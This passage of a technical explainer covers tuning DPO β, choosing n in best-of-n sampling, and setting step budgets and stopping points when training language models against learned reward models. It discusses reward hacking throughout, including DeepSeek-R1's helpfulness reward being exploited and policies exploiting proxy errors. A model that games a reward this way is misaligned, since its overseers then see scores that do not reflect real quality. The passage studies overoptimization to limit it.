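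AdamW doesn't cancel differences between pairs in the same batch, so when Lee and colleagues lower DPO's β for one pair, they also give that pair slightly less weight in the update. Their method therefore changes more than the penalty.

### Loss curves at different values

The DPO loss depends only on the product of β and the margin. A margin of 50 nats at a β of 0.01 gives a loss of 0.47, and so does a margin of 25 nats at 0.02. A 50-nat margin at 0.001 gives 0.67, slightly below the 0.69 at which every run starts.

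Kruzhilov trained two sets of SGD runs on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI preferences. The first set used a DPO β of 0.01, and the second used a β of 0.02 and half the learning rate. After the first pass through the data, their validation losses never differed by more than 0.005. But the policies trained with a β of 0.01 ended 0.81 nats per token from the reference policy, while those trained with 0.02 ended 0.28 nats per token from it. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points. The losses don't always match this closely, since two runs paired in the same way on a noisier dataset had losses up to 0.03 apart.

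Choosing DPO β by validation loss is a mistake. In one set of AdamW runs, the largest value, 0.015, had the lowest validation loss even though its policy had learned to separate the preference pairs the least. Developers can compare the unscaled margins instead. If the training code logs margins multiplied by DPO β, as it often does, they have to divide by β first.

Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by DPO β and subtracting a constant, which leaves the best policy unchanged but stops β from multiplying the gradient. The learning rate then controls the speed of training, DPO β controls only how soon the gradient shrinks as the margin between preferred and rejected responses grows, and loss curves for different β values are visibly separate. This makes tuning easier to interpret, but Kruzhilov doesn't claim that it beats ordinary DPO with a well-chosen learning rate. A wide margin also doesn't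 prove that a policy is good, since Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 curves show win rates falling as DPO policies drift too far from the reference model.

### Why 5 can be a smaller value than 0.1

The developers of Olmo 3, an open model family released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2025, fixed DPO β at 5, fifty times the common value of 0.1. They used a length-normalized loss, which divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *GroupDPO*, write the part in brackets as

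( DPO β / |y_w| ) · log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − ( DPO β / |y_l| ) · log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ]

where |y| is the length of a response. If both responses have the same length, this is ordinary DPO with DPO β divided by that length.

| Length of both responses (tokens) | Ordinary DPO β equivalent to 5 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 |
| 250 | 0.02 |
| 500 | 0.01 |
| 2,500 | 0.002 |

For all but very short responses, a β of 5 under the normalized loss is a weaker constraint than a β of 0.1 under the ordinary one. No exact conversion exists when the chosen and rejected responses differ in length. If the chosen response has 800 tokens and the rejected one 400, the normalized loss with a β of 5 weights them as ordinary DPO would with β values of 0.006 and 0.0125, respectively.

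With DPO β fixed, the Olmo 3 team swept the learning rate and the number of preference pairs. Training on more pairs helped up to a point and then hurt. That point differed between tasks, so no single dataset size is best for every task, and developers have to decide which tasks matter most. In a single pass through the data, the number of pairs determines the number of updates, so the team was in effect also sweeping the length of training.

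Leng and colleagues' results give some support for fixing DPO β under this loss. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model at β values of 2, 5, 10 and 15 with one learning rate, and its average benchmark score at the end of training varied only between 31.3 and 32.8. Their loss also included a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response, and without it the score at a β of 2 was 24.1 instead of 31.3.

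The extra term can matter more than DPO β because the margin measures only how much the chosen response gained relative to the rejected one. A margin of 20 nats can mean that the chosen response became 10 nats more probable and the rejected one 10 nats less, or that the chosen response became 30 nats less probable and the rejected one 50 nats less. The DPO loss is the same in both cases, but in the second, probability shifts toward unjudged responses, as Rafailov and colleagues saw in their toy problem. Raising DPO β makes training stop at a narrower margin, but it doesn't determine whether the chosen response becomes more or less probable.

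### A sweep with fresh comparisons

Ordinary DPO trains on preference pairs fixed in advance. Raychev and colleagues used online DPO, in which the current policy writes two stories for each prompt, a judge model picks the better one, and the policy trains on that choice. They tried β values of 0.1, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002 with a judge that answers directly, and had a larger gold model rate the stories.

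The smallest value, 0.002, gave the best result. Its highest gold rating was 1,122 Elo points, compared with 357 at 0.1. With that gap, the gold model would be expected to prefer the 0.002 policy's stories about 99% of the time. Ratings did not rise with every decrease in the value, as 0.02 scored slightly higher than 0.01.

That doesn't show that 0.002 is a good default. It was the lowest value they tried, so the best one may be lower still. The policy at 0.1 had also hardly moved. Its KL divergence in smoothed logs was only 0.06 when the 0.002 policy's was 0.89, and its rating was still climbing at the last recorded step. A higher learning rate or a longer run might have closed much of the gap.

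The gold rating also has limits. It came from a model trained on Reddit votes for short stories, and the sweep covered no other kind of writing. In another run, with a DPO β of 0.02, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated policy shared the same opening line. The gold model's ratings evidently did not penalize this repetition, which would bother a reader of several stories.

The result may not carry over to other judges either, because Raychev and colleagues ran the DPO β sweep only with a direct judge. In their main experiments, judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on held-out pairs but usually trained worse policies. Those policies also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 Elo points by the end of the run, compared with 60 for policies trained with direct judges. A weak constraint that works with a direct judge could therefore do more harm with a reasoning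 judge.

### Search grids in method papers

Papers that propose a variant of DPO are a useful source of tuned settings because they usually also report a search over the baseline's settings. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to DPO that keeps the combined probability of the two responses close to its original level. Pan and colleagues train a policy, then train the original model again with that policy as the reference.

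| Source | Values of DPO β tried for the DPO baseline | Best value | Learning rates tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Im and colleagues, Llama 8B | 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 | 0.01 | 3 |
| Im and colleagues, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B | 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.03 for both | 3 |
| Pan and colleagues, two base models | 7 values from 0.005 to 1 | 0.005 for both | 5 |
| Pan and colleagues, two instruction-tuned models | 7 values from 0.005 to 1 | 0.05 and 0.01 | 5 |
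| Raychev and colleagues, online DPO | 5 values from 0.002 to 0.1 | 0.002 | 1 |
| Leng and colleagues, Gemma 4B, length-normalized | 2, 5, 10, 15 | 10 | 1 |

Excluding the length-normalized loss, the best value of β was the lowest one tried in six of eight cases. No model did best at 0.1 or above. This suggests that 0.1 is often too strict, at least on benchmarks where a language model picks the better response. In those six cases, the researchers stopped searching too early to locate the optimum, which may be lower still.

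Pan and colleagues' method improved the length-controlled win rate of their larger base model on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.8% to 27.4%. The best DPO β for their method was 0.2, well inside the range they searched, but the baseline's best β was at the lower edge, so a better baseline may exist at 0.002. They did control for the extra compute of training twice. On an instruction-tuned Llama model, two passes of ordinary DPO reached 35.2%, compared with 39.3% for their method.

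Im and colleagues divided their search even less equally. They tried 9 combinations for the DPO baseline (three values of β and three learning rates) and 45 for their own method, which also used five values of the new penalty's weight. If every combination were equally good and scores differed only by chance, the best of 45 would still beat the best of 9 by about 0.7 standard deviations on average. Choosing settings this way is a form of best-of-n, with a benchmark as the proxy. They reduced the problem by selecting on AlpacaEval 1 and reporting AlpacaEval 2, where their method raised Llama's length-controlled win rate from 21.7% to 25.0%. On AlpacaEval 1, ordinary DPO was slightly ahead for two of the three models.

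Other baselines may have had even less tuning. Im and colleagues list no grid for DPO with an added term for the chosen response, although a term of this kind helped a lot in Leng and colleagues' runs. On Llama, that baseline's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 4.1%, down from 18.8% before training. A badly chosen weight or learning rate could explain this drop as easily as a flaw in the method could.

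Searching one setting at a time can also miss good combinations of settings. Pan and colleagues first compared values of DPO β at a single learning rate, then tried other learning rates with the two best values. If a larger DPO β needed a higher learning rate to do well, the first stage would have eliminated it.

### What to sweep first

Developers should usually sweep the learning rate first, at a fairly low DPO β such as 0.01 or a roughly equivalent length-normalized value. The learning rate changes how far the policy moves at every DPO β, whereas lowering DPO β does little once it is low enough for the push on the policy to stay near full strength throughout the run. If the sweep starts at 0.1, the policy may barely move, as in Raychev and colleagues' run, and the results may then reflect slow training more than the right constraint.

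In searches by Im and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues, which covered seven models, the best learning rates for the DPO baselines all lay between 1e-7 and 1e-6. Three or four values spaced by a factor of three would cover that range. Checkpoints saved during each run can also give an early indication of how much data is too much, though evaluating them takes extra work.

The developer next varies DPO β by a factor of about three in each direction, retesting the neighboring learning rates at each new value. If the best result is at the edge of the grid, the developer should extend the grid before drawing any conclusion. Each run's KL divergence and the change in the probability of the chosen responses are worth recording alongside its quality score. If two runs with different values of DPO β have the same drift and quality, their settings are equivalent in practice, and there is no reason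 to spend more compute distinguishing them.

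## Choosing the number of samples in best-of-n

Developers need another training run to test each new value of β or DPO β, but they can compare hundreds of values of n in best-of-n without training anything.

### Answers for users and data for training

Developers can use best-of-n when a user submits a prompt, to choose the answer that the user sees. They can also use it for training, in a method called rejection sampling. They run best-of-n in advance on a large set of prompts and fine-tune the model on the winning responses, so that it learns to write similar ones in a single attempt. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) studies how best-of-n relates to training methods such as RLHF and DPO.

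The amount of computation matters more when best-of-n is used to answer users than when it is used to produce training data. A service that answers a million prompts a day at n = 64 has to generate 64 million responses every day, while rejection sampling on 100,000 prompts at the same n generates 6.4 million responses once.

Returns diminish quickly in both cases, so *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) treats the choice of n as a trade-off between reward and compute. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of 4 responses averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 averages 1.77, the best of 64 averages 2.34 and the best of 256 averages 2.83. Each step quadruples the compute, while the gain shrinks from about 0.7 standard deviations to 0.6 and then 0.5.

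Those gains are in proxy reward, and errors in the reward model set a further limit. Best-of-n can only return responses sampled from the reference policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that the chance that best-of-n finds a rare exploit therefore depends on how often the policy writes it and on the number of draws. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a flaw that the reward model scores above everything else. Best-of-n returns a flawed response whenever the sample contains at least one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or 1.6% at n = 16, 6.2% at n = 64 and 63% at n = 1,000.

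In rejection sampling, the flaw would appear in 6.2% of the training examples at n = 64. If fine-tuning reproduced the data exactly, a second round of best-of-64 on the new model would return the flaw 98% of the time, because the best of 64 draws, each already the best of 64, is the best of 4,096. Developers who repeat rejection sampling with the same reward model should therefore multiply the values of n from all rounds to see how hard they have optimized. Unlike developers who use best-of-n on live answers, they can inspect the selected answers before training on them.

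### One pool of samples gives the whole curve

An appendix to *WebGPT* (2021) describes an efficient way to estimate the average gold score of best-of-n. The developer draws N responses to a prompt, where N is at least the largest n of interest, and averages the gold score of the winner over every subset of n responses. This requires much less sampling than running best-of-n many times, which uses n responses for each measurement and needs new ones for each value of n.

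Nobody has to list the subsets. Sort the responses by proxy reward from the lowest, i = 1, to the highest, i = N. Response i wins a subset when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it, so the share of subsets it wins is

weight of response i = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate is the sum of the gold scores multiplied by these weights. Each subset is a fair run of best-of-n, so the estimate is unbiased.

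Here is a case with N = 5 and invented gold scores.

| Rank by proxy reward | Gold score | Weight at n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.2 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 20% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.3 | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Expected gold score | | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

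At n = 3 there are 10 subsets. The fourth response is selected in 3 of them, because the other two responses must come from the three that score lower. Expected quality peaks at n = 2 and then falls, because the reward model gives its highest score to a poor response.

The top response has a weight of n/N, so at n = N the estimate depends on a single response per prompt and is very noisy. Drawing four times as many responses as the largest n being considered keeps that weight at or below 25%. The developer then averages the curves over a few hundred prompts. For N above about 1,000, the values of C can be too large for ordinary floating-point numbers. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an equivalent formula that cancels the common factors first. The paper covers the special case in which the same reward is used to select and measure responses, but the weights are identical.

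Gold scores are the main expense. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the estimator as standard practice and notes that it requires scoring all N responses to every prompt, though testing another reward model on the same pool then needs no new labels. With 300 prompts and N = 256, that is 76,800 gold scores, which usually means using a stronger model as the judge. Human raters can skip most of the pool, because for n of 16 or more, the 64 responses that the reward model ranks highest out of 256 carry about 99% of the weight in the estimate.

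The WebGPT team used a second reward model, trained on a separate part of the comparisons, to supply the gold scores. This model's predictions matched human preferences well up to n = 64. The team expected its predictions to be too high at much larger n, because selection would eventually exploit the second model's errors too.

### Where true quality stops rising

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the n at which expected true reward stops rising and starts to fall the hacking threshold. To locate it, they replace each proxy score with its percentile u among the reference policy's responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let g(u) be the average gold reward of responses at percentile u. Best-of-n picks percentile u with density n·u^(n−1), so the expected gold reward is the integral of g(u)·n·u^(n−1). Setting its derivative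 with respect to n to zero gives the condition for the threshold:

∫ g(u) · (1 + n·log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0, for u from 0 to 1

The factor 1 + n·log u is negative below the percentile e^(−1/n) and positive above it, so raising n shifts probability from responses below that percentile to those above it. At n = 64 this is the 98.5th percentile, so raising n further helps only if the top 1.5% of responses by proxy reward really are better than the ones they displace.

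In Khalaf and colleagues' toy example, gold reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is a response's percentile by proxy reward, and is highest at the 92nd percentile. The expected gold reward is then proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)) and peaks at n = √156, or about 12.5. On a scale where the best possible response scores 1, it is 0.19 at n = 1, 0.65 at n = 8, 0.68 at n = 12 and 0.32 at n = 80. Eight samples achieve 95% of the peak score with two-thirds as many samples as n = 12, so at inference time the n that maximizes expected gold reward is better treated as an upper limit than as a target.

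HedgeTune needs a calibration set of responses with both proxy and gold scores. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles, replaces the integral with a sum, searches numerically for the n that makes the sum zero, and rounds to a whole number. The developer needs gold scores only for this calibration, not when the system is in use.

The curve of expected gold reward can have more than one peak or trough, contrary to a theorem HedgeTune relies on, which rules this out for any gold reward function. If the gold reward is g(u) = u − u³⁰/3 + u¹⁰⁰⁰/10, its expected value rises to 0.83 at n = 13, falls to 0.72 around n = 400, and climbs back to 0.76 by n = 10,000. The proof fails because it applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. The curve has a single peak if g itself rises once and then falls, but a developer can't assume that it does. Computing the whole curve with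 the WebGPT estimator avoids the problem and uses the same data.

For tasks with right and wrong answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) explains the decline by comparing the highest scores of correct and incorrect responses. For example, correct and incorrect responses might be equally common, with normally distributed scores. If correct responses average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, correct responses outnumber incorrect ones two to one among scores above 1. The two are equally common above 3, and incorrect responses outnumber correct ones almost three to one above 4. When n is large, the selected response usually scores above 4, so it is more likely to be incorrect.

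The paper derives a warning sign that n is too large from the reward model's scores alone, without gold labels. It works when the scores form two separate clusters, one for correct and one for incorrect responses. It may fail when incorrect responses score higher on average, which is when a developer would most need it.

### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). At λ = 0 every response is equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. With three responses that score 0, 1 and 2, the highest-scoring one is picked 67% of the time at λ = 1 and 98% at λ = 4. For a fixed λ, drawing more responses brings the result closer to the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient 1/λ, so raising n doesn't strengthen optimization without limit, but practitioners have to tune λ as well as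 n.

Khalaf and colleagues propose best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-n with n set to 1 plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. Its only setting is the distribution's mean, μ. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the ideal policy with the same average reward. Developers could use it to preview the effects of different KL coefficients without training a policy for each. The preview would be approximate, because making rewards uniform means replacing scores with percentiles, while reinforcement learning normally uses the raw scores.

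Khalaf and colleagues first tested these rules on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, using a proxy whose top scores they had deliberately reversed. They measured how often the chosen summary beat a random one by a set margin. On this measure, soft selection with the best λ improved on best-of-n by about 10% from n ≈ 50 onward, even when only the top 5% of scores were reversed.

A more realistic test used 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each and proxies with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. With some proxies, quality followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling as n increased, and the pattern was clearer when the proxies had less training data or when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With others, quality fell from the start, so n = 1 was best. In a few runs, quality was flat or falling at small and medium n and then rose suddenly, so a search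 that assumes a single peak may work poorly.

Where quality did rise and then fall as n grew, soft selection with a well-chosen λ reached about the same maximum as best-of-n and then stayed nearly level. Soft selection therefore protects against too large an n, but it doesn't give better answers than best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Finding the right λ also takes the same gold scores that could be used to find the right n.

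### Whether best-of-n is optimal

Two theoretical papers reach different conclusions about whether developers should replace best-of-n with a more sophisticated method. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n can fall short of the best achievable result even with an ideal n. Sriraman and Block (2026) proved in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that best-of-n is essentially optimal when n is well tuned. Both results can be true because they start from different assumptions.

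| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | High average true reward | High win rate against the reference policy |
| Reward model's error | Mean squared difference from the true reward | Share of response pairs that it ranks wrongly |
| Best-of-n with the best n | Can fall short of the optimum | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-n with too large an n | Gets worse | Gets worse |

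Huang and colleagues compare best-of-n with a better target policy. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses, and let R be the maximum reward. Let C be the average, over the target policy's responses, of how many times more probable each is under the target than under the reference policy. Up to a constant factor, and once n is large enough relative to C, best-of-n falls short of the target by at most

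R · C · log(R/ε) / n + √n · ε

The first term covers the risk that none of the n samples is good enough, and it shrinks as n grows. The second term covers errors in the reward model. Best-of-n makes any response at most n times as probable as it would be in a single draw, so the mean squared error on the chosen responses is at most n · ε², and the root mean squared error is at most √n · ε.

With the n that best balances the two terms, the shortfall is roughly proportional to ε^(2/3), compared with ε for the best possible method. Making the reward model eight times as accurate would therefore reduce the guaranteed shortfall by a factor of eight with the best method but only four with best-of-n. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which best-of-n does no better than the ε^(2/3) rate.

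Their alternative applies pessimism, the principle of distrusting high scores on responses the reward model has rarely seen. It multiplies each response's reference probability by a weight, which is (score − t)/c if the score is above a cutoff t and zero otherwise. The developer chooses c. The method uses one pool of responses to estimate the t that makes the probabilities sum to 1, then draws a second pool and accepts responses from it at random according to their weights. Because the weights grow only linearly with the score, a response 10 points above the cutoff gets 10 times the weight of one 1 point above it. Under the ideal policy for a KL penalty with β = 1, it would get about 8,100 times the weight. For a fixed c, the method's guarantee holds however many responses it draws.

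Sriraman and Block object that nobody observes a numerical true reward for open-ended tasks; people only compare responses, so win rate is a more natural goal. They also note that doubling all of a reward model's scores changes its squared error but not which response best-of-n picks. The cases in which best-of-n does badly under Huang and colleagues' assumptions depend on rare responses with very large rewards, which hardly affect win rate.

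Which theory applies depends on whether the developer cares about win rate or average reward. A policy that is slightly better than another nine times out of ten and dangerously wrong the tenth time has a 90% win rate but may have a much lower average reward. There is a good case for plain best-of-n for a chatbot that people judge by comparison, while average reward seems the better goal for medical advice. When responses are simply right or wrong, the two goals coincide, and a well-tuned best-of-n is optimal according to both papers.

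Developers can't get the value of n from either theory, so they still have to measure how the win rate changes with n. Sriraman and Block's bound on the loss in win rate from reward-model errors is proportional to n · e · log(1/e), where e is the share of pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly. A win rate can't fall by more than 1, so the bound is useless once it reaches 1. Ignoring the constant, that happens by n = 22 for a reward model that misranks 1% of pairs and by n = 4 for one that misranks 20%.

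Too large an n is harmful under both theories, so Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that avoids this. It draws N responses, keeps the top N/M by score, and returns one of those at random. With N = 640 and M = 64, it picks from the top 10. For a fixed M, increasing N brings the result closer to a random pick from the top 1/M of all possible responses, and quality doesn't decline. M still needs tuning, because too large an M overoptimizes just as too large an n does. Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual choice.

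### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) apply pessimism to individual responses. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the policy. The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar responses, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward model's score. This adds about as much computation as scoring each response a second time.

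They tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on grade-school math (GSM8K), harder math (MATH-500) and a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). They trained the network only on GSM8K problems. The table gives accuracy at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
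| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the decline and also raised the peak, which soft selection did not do in Khalaf and colleagues' realistic test. But on the two benchmarks outside the network's training data, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response worked best, so the reward model evidently ranked responses poorly there. Yu and colleagues tested only problems with a correct answer. Choosing familiar responses makes sense when most ordinary attempts are sound, but it could be a bad rule for creative writing.

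The strength of the penalty is another setting to tune. On GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 was 72.5% with a penalty weight of 0.2, 81.0% with a weight of 0.8, and 79.8% with the penalty alone.

### A test in robot control

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used best-of-n to choose a simulated robot's movements. The robot's policy proposed N short sequences of actions, and a physics simulator predicted the result of each and scored it for safety and progress. The robot carried out five control steps of the highest-scoring sequence and then chose again, up to 40 times per attempt. The researchers added errors to this simulator but not to the robot's actual environment.

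With a single proposal, the robot completed 43.8% of attempts safely and broke a safety rule in 10.3%. With 75 proposals and an accurate simulator, those rates were 49.8% and 4.5%. The next table shows safe completions and violations at N = 75 with each planted error. For soft selection, the table uses the λ setting that the researchers highlighted out of the four they tried.

| Planted error | Best-of-75 | Soft selection from 75 |
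|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm responds too weakly | 48.7% and 7.8% | 53.0% and 5.2% |
| Simulated arm responds too strongly | 47.8% and 9.5% | 52.2% and 7.2% |
| Noise in predicted object positions | 44.5% and 9.8% | 45.8% and 8.2% |

Each figure comes from 600 attempts. If these were independent, the gain from 48.7% to 53.0% would be about 1.5 standard errors, which is weak evidence. Choosing the best of four settings on the same attempts also exaggerates the gain somewhat. However, there were gains with all three errors. With each of the two arm errors, but not with noisy object positions, soft selection also completed more attempts safely than best-of-75 did with an accurate simulator. That could be due to chance, or to the score being a flawed proxy, since it covers only the next five steps.

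Some of the 60 task settings had larger declines than the average. In the hardest tasks near people, when the arm responded too strongly in the simulator, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75. Adjusting the relative weight of safety and progress reversed this decline. Across all tasks, however, the adjustment helped little when the arm responded too strongly and made results worse when it responded too weakly.

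Khattar and colleagues also tried a strict filter that rejected every action the simulator predicted to be unsafe. With noisy object positions, the number of unsafe actions that passed the filter and were selected rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75 over the same set of decisions. The simulator had predicted all of these actions to be safe, so a stricter filter on its predictions would not have caught them.

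## Choosing a step budget and a stopping point

Developers can set a step budget before training starts. They can also stop a run when a measurement shows falling quality, or train past the likely peak and pick the best saved checkpoint.

A step budget based on an earlier run requires no measurement during the new one, but it is only as reliable as that earlier run. Stopping based on measurements saves compute, but developers have to act on noisy results during the run. Choosing a checkpoint afterwards uses the whole curve, but it wastes the steps after the peak and favors checkpoints that scored well by chance. If five checkpoints are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will on average be 2.3 points too high. Retesting the chosen checkpoint on new prompts gives a fair estimate.

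Practitioners can test every shorter budget using checkpoints from one long run, so a step budget takes much less compute to tune than a KL coefficient. This works best with a constant learning rate. If the schedule instead lowers the rate toward zero by the planned end, as many do, the halfway checkpoint of a 1,000-step run differs from the result of a 500-step run.

### What a step count leaves out

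How far a step moves the policy depends on the learning rate and on how consistently successive updates push in the same direction. For a small change δ in the parameters,

KL ≈ ½ · δᵀFδ

where the matrix F measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to its parameters. If t updates each move the parameters by η in the same direction, the total change is ηt and the KL divergence grows with η²t². If the directions were random, the total change would grow only with √t, and the KL divergence with η²t. The roughly quadratic growth that Gao and colleagues saw without a KL penalty suggests that their updates kept pushing the same way. In that case, doubling the learning rate moves the policy about as far as doubling the number of steps. A larger batch makes each update less noisy, so successive updates agree more.

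Developers can use the quadratic rule to roughly forecast the KL divergence. If it is 0.4 nats at step 50, it should reach 10 nats around step 250, because five times the steps give 25 times the divergence. A KL penalty or a falling learning rate slows the growth, so the forecast would be too high.

Step budgets also transfer poorly between models. Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters had a lower KL divergence than one with 1.2 billion after the same number of steps. Since true quality peaked at almost the same divergence for both, the larger policy should have needed more steps to reach its peak. In Raychev and colleagues' runs with reasoning judges, the largest policy peaked earliest. A budget tuned on a small model can therefore be too short or too long for a larger one.

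### DeepSeek's 400 steps

The best-known step limit on a learned reward comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model. The second of two reinforcement learning stages lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400. For the first 1,300 steps, the model trained on reasoning problems with verifiable rewards, plus a small reward for staying in one language. DeepSeek then added general requests, which two learned reward models scored.

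One of these models scored helpfulness. DeepSeek trained it on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, had compared each pair four times, with the responses in random order. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner and ensured that chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths overall, to avoid a length bias. The other model scored safety and was trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labeled safe or unsafe.

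*DeepSeek-R1* reports that, even with these precautions, more steps with the preference reward may lead to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model. DeepSeek saw this with the helpfulness model. A figure in the supplement shows the reward rising during training while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, falls.

The figure is good evidence that optimizing the learned reward damaged another ability. It doesn't show when helpfulness peaked, because Codeforces doesn't measure helpfulness. DeepSeek's account of the stage explains why the company limited the preference phase, but not why it chose 400 steps.

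The KL penalty probably did little to limit total drift. In the first stage, its coefficient was 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. The second stage kept most of these settings. If those included the replacement schedule, the reference policy changed again 300 steps into the preference phase, so the penalty never measured the policy's full drift from the start of that phase.

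DeepSeek trained much longer when the reward was verifiable. *DeepSeek-R1* also describes R1-Zero, which was trained for 10,400 steps using only rule-based rewards. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training.

### Putting the learned reward last

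The *Rufus-Air* team also left its learned preference reward until the end, to shorten the time that a gameable reward is under optimization pressure. The team ordered its stages mainly by how easily a policy could game each reward, and it considered the open-ended preference reward the real risk. An instruction-following stage ran early even though a language model judged the responses, because the policy was already close to meeting the judge's criteria and had little room to exploit the judge.

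In a pipeline like this one, where each stage optimizes its own reward, the order alone can't limit exposure to the preference reward, because the preference stage would have the same number of updates if it came earlier. Exposure was limited because the run was short, and the team released the checkpoint from iteration 29. Putting the stage last does have another advantage, since no later stage has to build on habits that the policy learned from a flawed reward. In DeepSeek's second stage, the order did reduce exposure, because the preference reward was added only near the end of a longer run.

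The two preference phases are similar in length when measured in rounds of generating responses, but not in updates. The DeepSeek column is based on the assumption that the second stage kept the first stage's batch size and learning rate.

| | *DeepSeek-R1*, preference phase | *Rufus-Air*, preference stage |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of generation | 25 | 29 |
| Updates | 400 | About 58 |
| Responses | About 205,000, including reasoning problems | About 110,000 |
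| Learning rate | 0.000003 | 0.000001 |

DeepSeek made about seven times as many updates, each at three times the learning rate, so the product of update count and learning rate is about 20 times as large. The models differ too much to convert this into a ratio of KL divergences, but directly comparing "400 steps" with "29 iterations" would be misleading.

The preference stage raised *Rufus-Air*'s win rates on Arena-Hard and left the model's other abilities mostly unchanged. Scores on an instruction-following test and two mathematics competitions changed by at most 1.3 points. The score on Seal-0, a set of difficult search questions, fell from 54.0% just before the preference stage to 51.4% in the final model, but this drop may be noise.

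The team says that its order of stages worked but that it hasn't shown this order to be optimal. It also warns that later stages can still undo earlier gains, because every stage updates the same parameters.

### A second reward model as a check

Developers who use a measurement to decide when to stop training need one that the policy isn't optimizing. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimized policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the held-out model scored the policies lower than the training model did. Larger reward models were more robust.

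A peak in the held-out score is a better signal to stop than a gap between the training and held-out scores. A gap alone is not a reason to stop, because some of it appears as soon as the policy starts to benefit from random errors in the training reward model, when true quality can still be rising.

Even that peak can come too late, because the held-out score doesn't expose errors that both models share. Suppose the training model's score is X + S + E₁ and the held-out model's is X + S + E₂, where X is true quality, S is a shared error and E₁ and E₂ are separate errors. If all four are independent and normally distributed, with a variance of 1 for X and 0.5 for each error, then each point gained on the training score raises the held-out score by 0.75 points on average, but true quality by only 0.5. The held-out score therefore shows a shortfall of 0.25 points, which is half the true shortfall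 of 0.5.

Both models are likely to share errors when they learn from the same labelers and prompts. If labelers favor long or flattering answers, both models will learn that preference from their halves of the data. Gao and colleagues cited substantial correlation between reward models as one reason results with a gold model might not carry over to real settings. A held-out model with a different architecture, trained on labels from a different group, should share fewer errors.

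Splitting the data also leaves less for the reward model that trains the policy. A developer could use the split only to find a stopping point, then train the final reward model on all the data. The measured stopping point should then tend to be earlier than necessary, since a policy can usually be optimized further against a reward model trained on more data before the policy gets worse.

### Unusual responses inside the reward model

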